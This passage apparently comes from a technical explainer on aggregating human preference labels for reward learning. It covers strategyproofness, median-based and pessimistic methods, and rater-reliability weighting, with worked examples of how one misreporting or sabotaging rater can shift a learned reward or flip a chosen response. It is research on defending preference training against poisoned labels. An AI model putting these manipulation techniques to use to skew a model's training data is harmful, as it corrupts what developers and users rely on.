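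The median of the ten gaps is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth values when sorted. When the other nine raters agree, both values are −0.41 whatever the tenth reports, so a misreport can't shift the median. The tenth rater's honest preference for A can't shift it either, although it would raise the pooled gap from −0.41 to −0.28.

The median can move a long way when the other nine raters disagree. Suppose five of them have a gap of −2 and four have a gap of 2. With the tenth rater's truthful gap of 0.85, the median is the midpoint of −2 and 0.85, or −0.58. If the tenth rater always reports A, the median becomes the midpoint of −2 and 2, or 0. The median shifts by 0.58, while the pooled gap would shift by only 0.12. In general, one rater can move the median of ten by at most half the distance between the others' fourth and sixth values.

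Using the lower of the two middle values, instead of their midpoint, removes the benefit of exaggerating in this example. One rater may still be able to move the result. If four of the others are at −2 and five at 2, the lower middle value is the tenth rater's own 0.85. The tenth rater could move it as far as −2 or 2 by misreporting, but that would take it further from their true gap. A rater who wants the pooled gap to match their own has no reason to lie, but a saboteur could still cause a large shift.

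### When misreporting pays

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if, whatever the other raters submit, no rater can expect a better policy, judged by their own true reward, by labeling according to a different reward. A weaker version, ε-strategyproofness, allows a rater to gain at most ε by misreporting.

Strategyproofness means that a rater cannot gain by misreporting, but it does not limit how far a rater can move the estimate. For example, a method that always follows one chosen rater is strategyproof, even though that rater alone determines the estimate. Strategyproofness also does not protect against a rater who is careless or wants to damage the model.

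Their most striking failure concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method from 2024 that fits each rater's reward separately and chooses the policy with the highest combined reward, allowing for uncertainty. The example assumes unlimited data, so every reported reward is known exactly. A version with ten raters works as follows:

- Nine raters care only about feature 1, with a weight of 1 each. The tenth cares only about feature 2, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about feature 3.
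- Response A scores almost 1 on feature 1 and zero on the others. Response B scores 0.01 on feature 2 and very slightly more on feature 3 than A scores on feature 1.
- With truthful reports, A's combined reward is about 9 and B's is 0.01, so the method chooses A.
- If the tenth rater instead reports a weight of 9 on feature 3 and zero on the others, B's combined reported reward becomes slightly higher than A's, and the method chooses B.

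The tenth rater gains 0.01 and the others lose almost everything. The misreport works only because the method accepts a reported weight as large as the other nine raters' weights put together. If no reported weight could exceed 1, B's combined reward would be at most about 1.

The example does not carry over directly to a pooled likelihood. Suppose all ten raters compared A with B equally often and the developer pooled their labels. The other nine would pick A 73% of the time, and the tenth, if truthful, would pick it about half the time. By always reporting B, the tenth rater would lower A's pooled rate from 71% to 66%, and A would stay ahead. Pooling counts each label once, however extreme the reward behind it. But if only the tenth rater's pairs tested feature 3, that rater's local share would be 100% and pooling would not protect against the misreports.

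### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can produce as little as 1/k of the best achievable total reward, however much data it uses. The proof turns elections into reward-learning problems with one prompt, where each candidate is a response, and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to that theorem, a deterministic, strategyproof voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates must always follow the same voter's preferences.

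Suppose the method always follows rater 1, whose favorite response is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. Rater 1's second choice is worth almost 1 to them and is everyone else's favorite, worth 1 to each. With ten raters, the chosen response has a total reward of about 1, while the second choice has a total of almost 10. Following a rater picked at random can be equally bad. If each rater has a different favorite that the others find worthless, and all share a second choice worth nearly as much, the total is again about 1.

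These are worst cases, and they depend on having many possible responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues study models that make a series of choices between two options, a setting that allows more strategyproof rules. They prove that truthful reporting is optimal if each choice follows a vote in which extra support for an option never reduces its chance of being chosen. Majority voting and following a randomly chosen rater both meet this condition.

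Such votes ignore how strongly people care. Following a random rater can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total reward if a few people care strongly about something that the majority mildly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses on four datasets covering kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language-model responses. Preferences in those datasets did not follow the worst-case pattern.

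### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. It fits a separate reward to each rater's comparisons and draws a confidence region around each one. For every way of picking one reward from each region, it takes the median weight on each feature. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these medians. They call the method pessimistic because of this caution about uncertain estimates.

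The main assumption is that policies can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere within a fixed range. If the median weights were known exactly, the best policy would push each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on the sign of its median weight. A rater who wants more of a feature gains nothing from exaggerating, because a positive weight already counts as one vote for a positive median. This holds only if the number of raters is odd or a rule picks one of the two middle values. If the median is instead the midpoint of those two values, exaggeration can turn a negative median positive.

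The assumption rules out the elections behind the 1/k limit, in which choosing one response means giving up the others. It is also unrealistic for many features of text. For instance, a response cannot be both extremely short and extremely detailed.

Small errors in estimating the weights can change a sign and give a rater some reason to misreport. With n comparisons per rater and d features, the rater can gain at most about κ√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor κ is larger when the rater's pairs give little information about features that some policy might use. A rater cannot change κ by misreporting, because it depends on the pairs, not the labels.

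The loss in average reward compared with the best policy is also bounded. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is √(d/k) plus k√(d/n) times another coverage factor. If that factor is 1 and there are d = 32 features, each term equals 0.1 when k = 3,200 raters each make about n = 33 billion comparisons. The method may do much better than its bound, but the guarantee is weak for datasets of realistic size.

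The first term also needs an assumption that is missing from the proof. The proof assumes that the median and the average converge as the number of raters grows, which is true if preferences are symmetric around their average but not in general. Suppose 80% of raters put a weight of −1 on a feature and 20% put a weight of 5 on it. The average is 0.2 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The method would then minimize a feature that raises the average reward.

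### Estimating each rater's reliability

Other methods keep a single shared reward but estimate how much to trust each rater. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward gap by a competence coefficient between −1 and 1, much like Hosseini and colleagues' trust coefficient. Negative values again reverse a rater's labels.

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. On the original data it ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, against 79.0% for plain Bradley–Terry. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences, so there was probably little left to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%.

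The advantage was much larger with artificial workers who chose at random, always favored one side of the screen, or deliberately gave wrong answers. Even when these made up 44.4% of all workers, methods with signed coefficients kept most of their accuracy, while plain Bradley–Terry's fell substantially. But age and reading level have correct answers, so disagreement in these tests is mostly error.

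*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) allows only positive judge coefficients, so poor judges lose influence but their labels are never reversed. The judges are language models, which Xu, Tan and colleagues say rarely behave adversarially. In simulations where judges differed in reliability, plain Bradley–Terry's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. Under the judge-aware method, a judge who always agrees with the fitted ranking gets a very large coefficient, so a rater could gain influence by exaggerating a popular view.

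*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a weight to each comparison rather than to each rater. With a weight of 1 the label is used as given, with one half it has no effect, and with 0 it is reversed. The win rate of a language model fine-tuned this way did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

They also prove a limit on what any such method can learn from one label. Even if the true reward gap r is known and flipped labels are as common as correct ones, the chance of misjudging whether a label was flipped is at least 1/(1 + e^|r|), which is the rate at which honest raters pick the less popular response. This minimum is 40% for a gap of 0.41 and 10% for a gap of 2.20. Identifying every flipped label among 10,000 comparisons would require gaps of around 9 or more, where honest raters almost never disagree.

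### Misreporters and honest dissenters

None of these models can reliably distinguish a misreporter from an honest dissenter. In the ten-rater example, the other nine raters' coefficients are fixed at 1. If the tenth rater's coefficient can take any value, its estimate is −2.1 when the rater honestly reports A 70% of the time, and it decreases without limit when the rater misreports by always choosing A. The estimated gap is −0.41 in both cases, the same as without this rater. If coefficients must be positive, an honest tenth rater's coefficient shrinks toward zero and the gap approaches −0.41. But if this rater always reports A, the likelihood is highest with an extremely large coefficient and a gap just above zero, so the misreport shifts the gap by about 0.41 and puts A narrowly ahead.

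If the coefficient is limited to between −1 and 1, the best value for the tenth rater is −1, so the fit counts their labels in reverse. The gap is −0.45 if they are honest and −0.58 if they always report A. Both are further toward B than if the rater had never taken part, even though the rater prefers A. They would help A more by choosing labels with a coin flip, which would bring their coefficient to about zero and the gap to −0.41.

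More pairs provide more evidence about whether a rater agrees with the others, but not about whether the rater is honest. Reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient leaves the likelihood unchanged, so something outside the likelihood must determine which group to trust. Hosseini and colleagues use a training procedure that favors the larger group, and they describe this as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". In their simulations, the procedure learned the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and in none with one reliable rater and three adversaries.

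Selective misreporting is also harder to correct than always opposing everyone. When the simulated adversary reversed their preferences only sometimes, the estimated trust was near zero or slightly positive, so the method down-weighted their labels instead of reversing them. Suppose honest raters side with the majority 90% of the time, and one rater labels 90 pairs honestly but deliberately opposes the majority on 10 others. That rater sides with the majority on about 81 of the 100 pairs, which gives a coefficient of about 0.66, so the 10 false labels still have considerable influence.

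An honest rater with a minority view on those 10 pairs could submit the same labels and would get the same coefficient. Distinguishing this rater from a misreporting one requires information from outside the comparisons. Shejole and colleagues note that many platforms test workers on questions with known answers. These tests can catch careless raters, but someone who lies only about contested preferences could answer every test question correctly.
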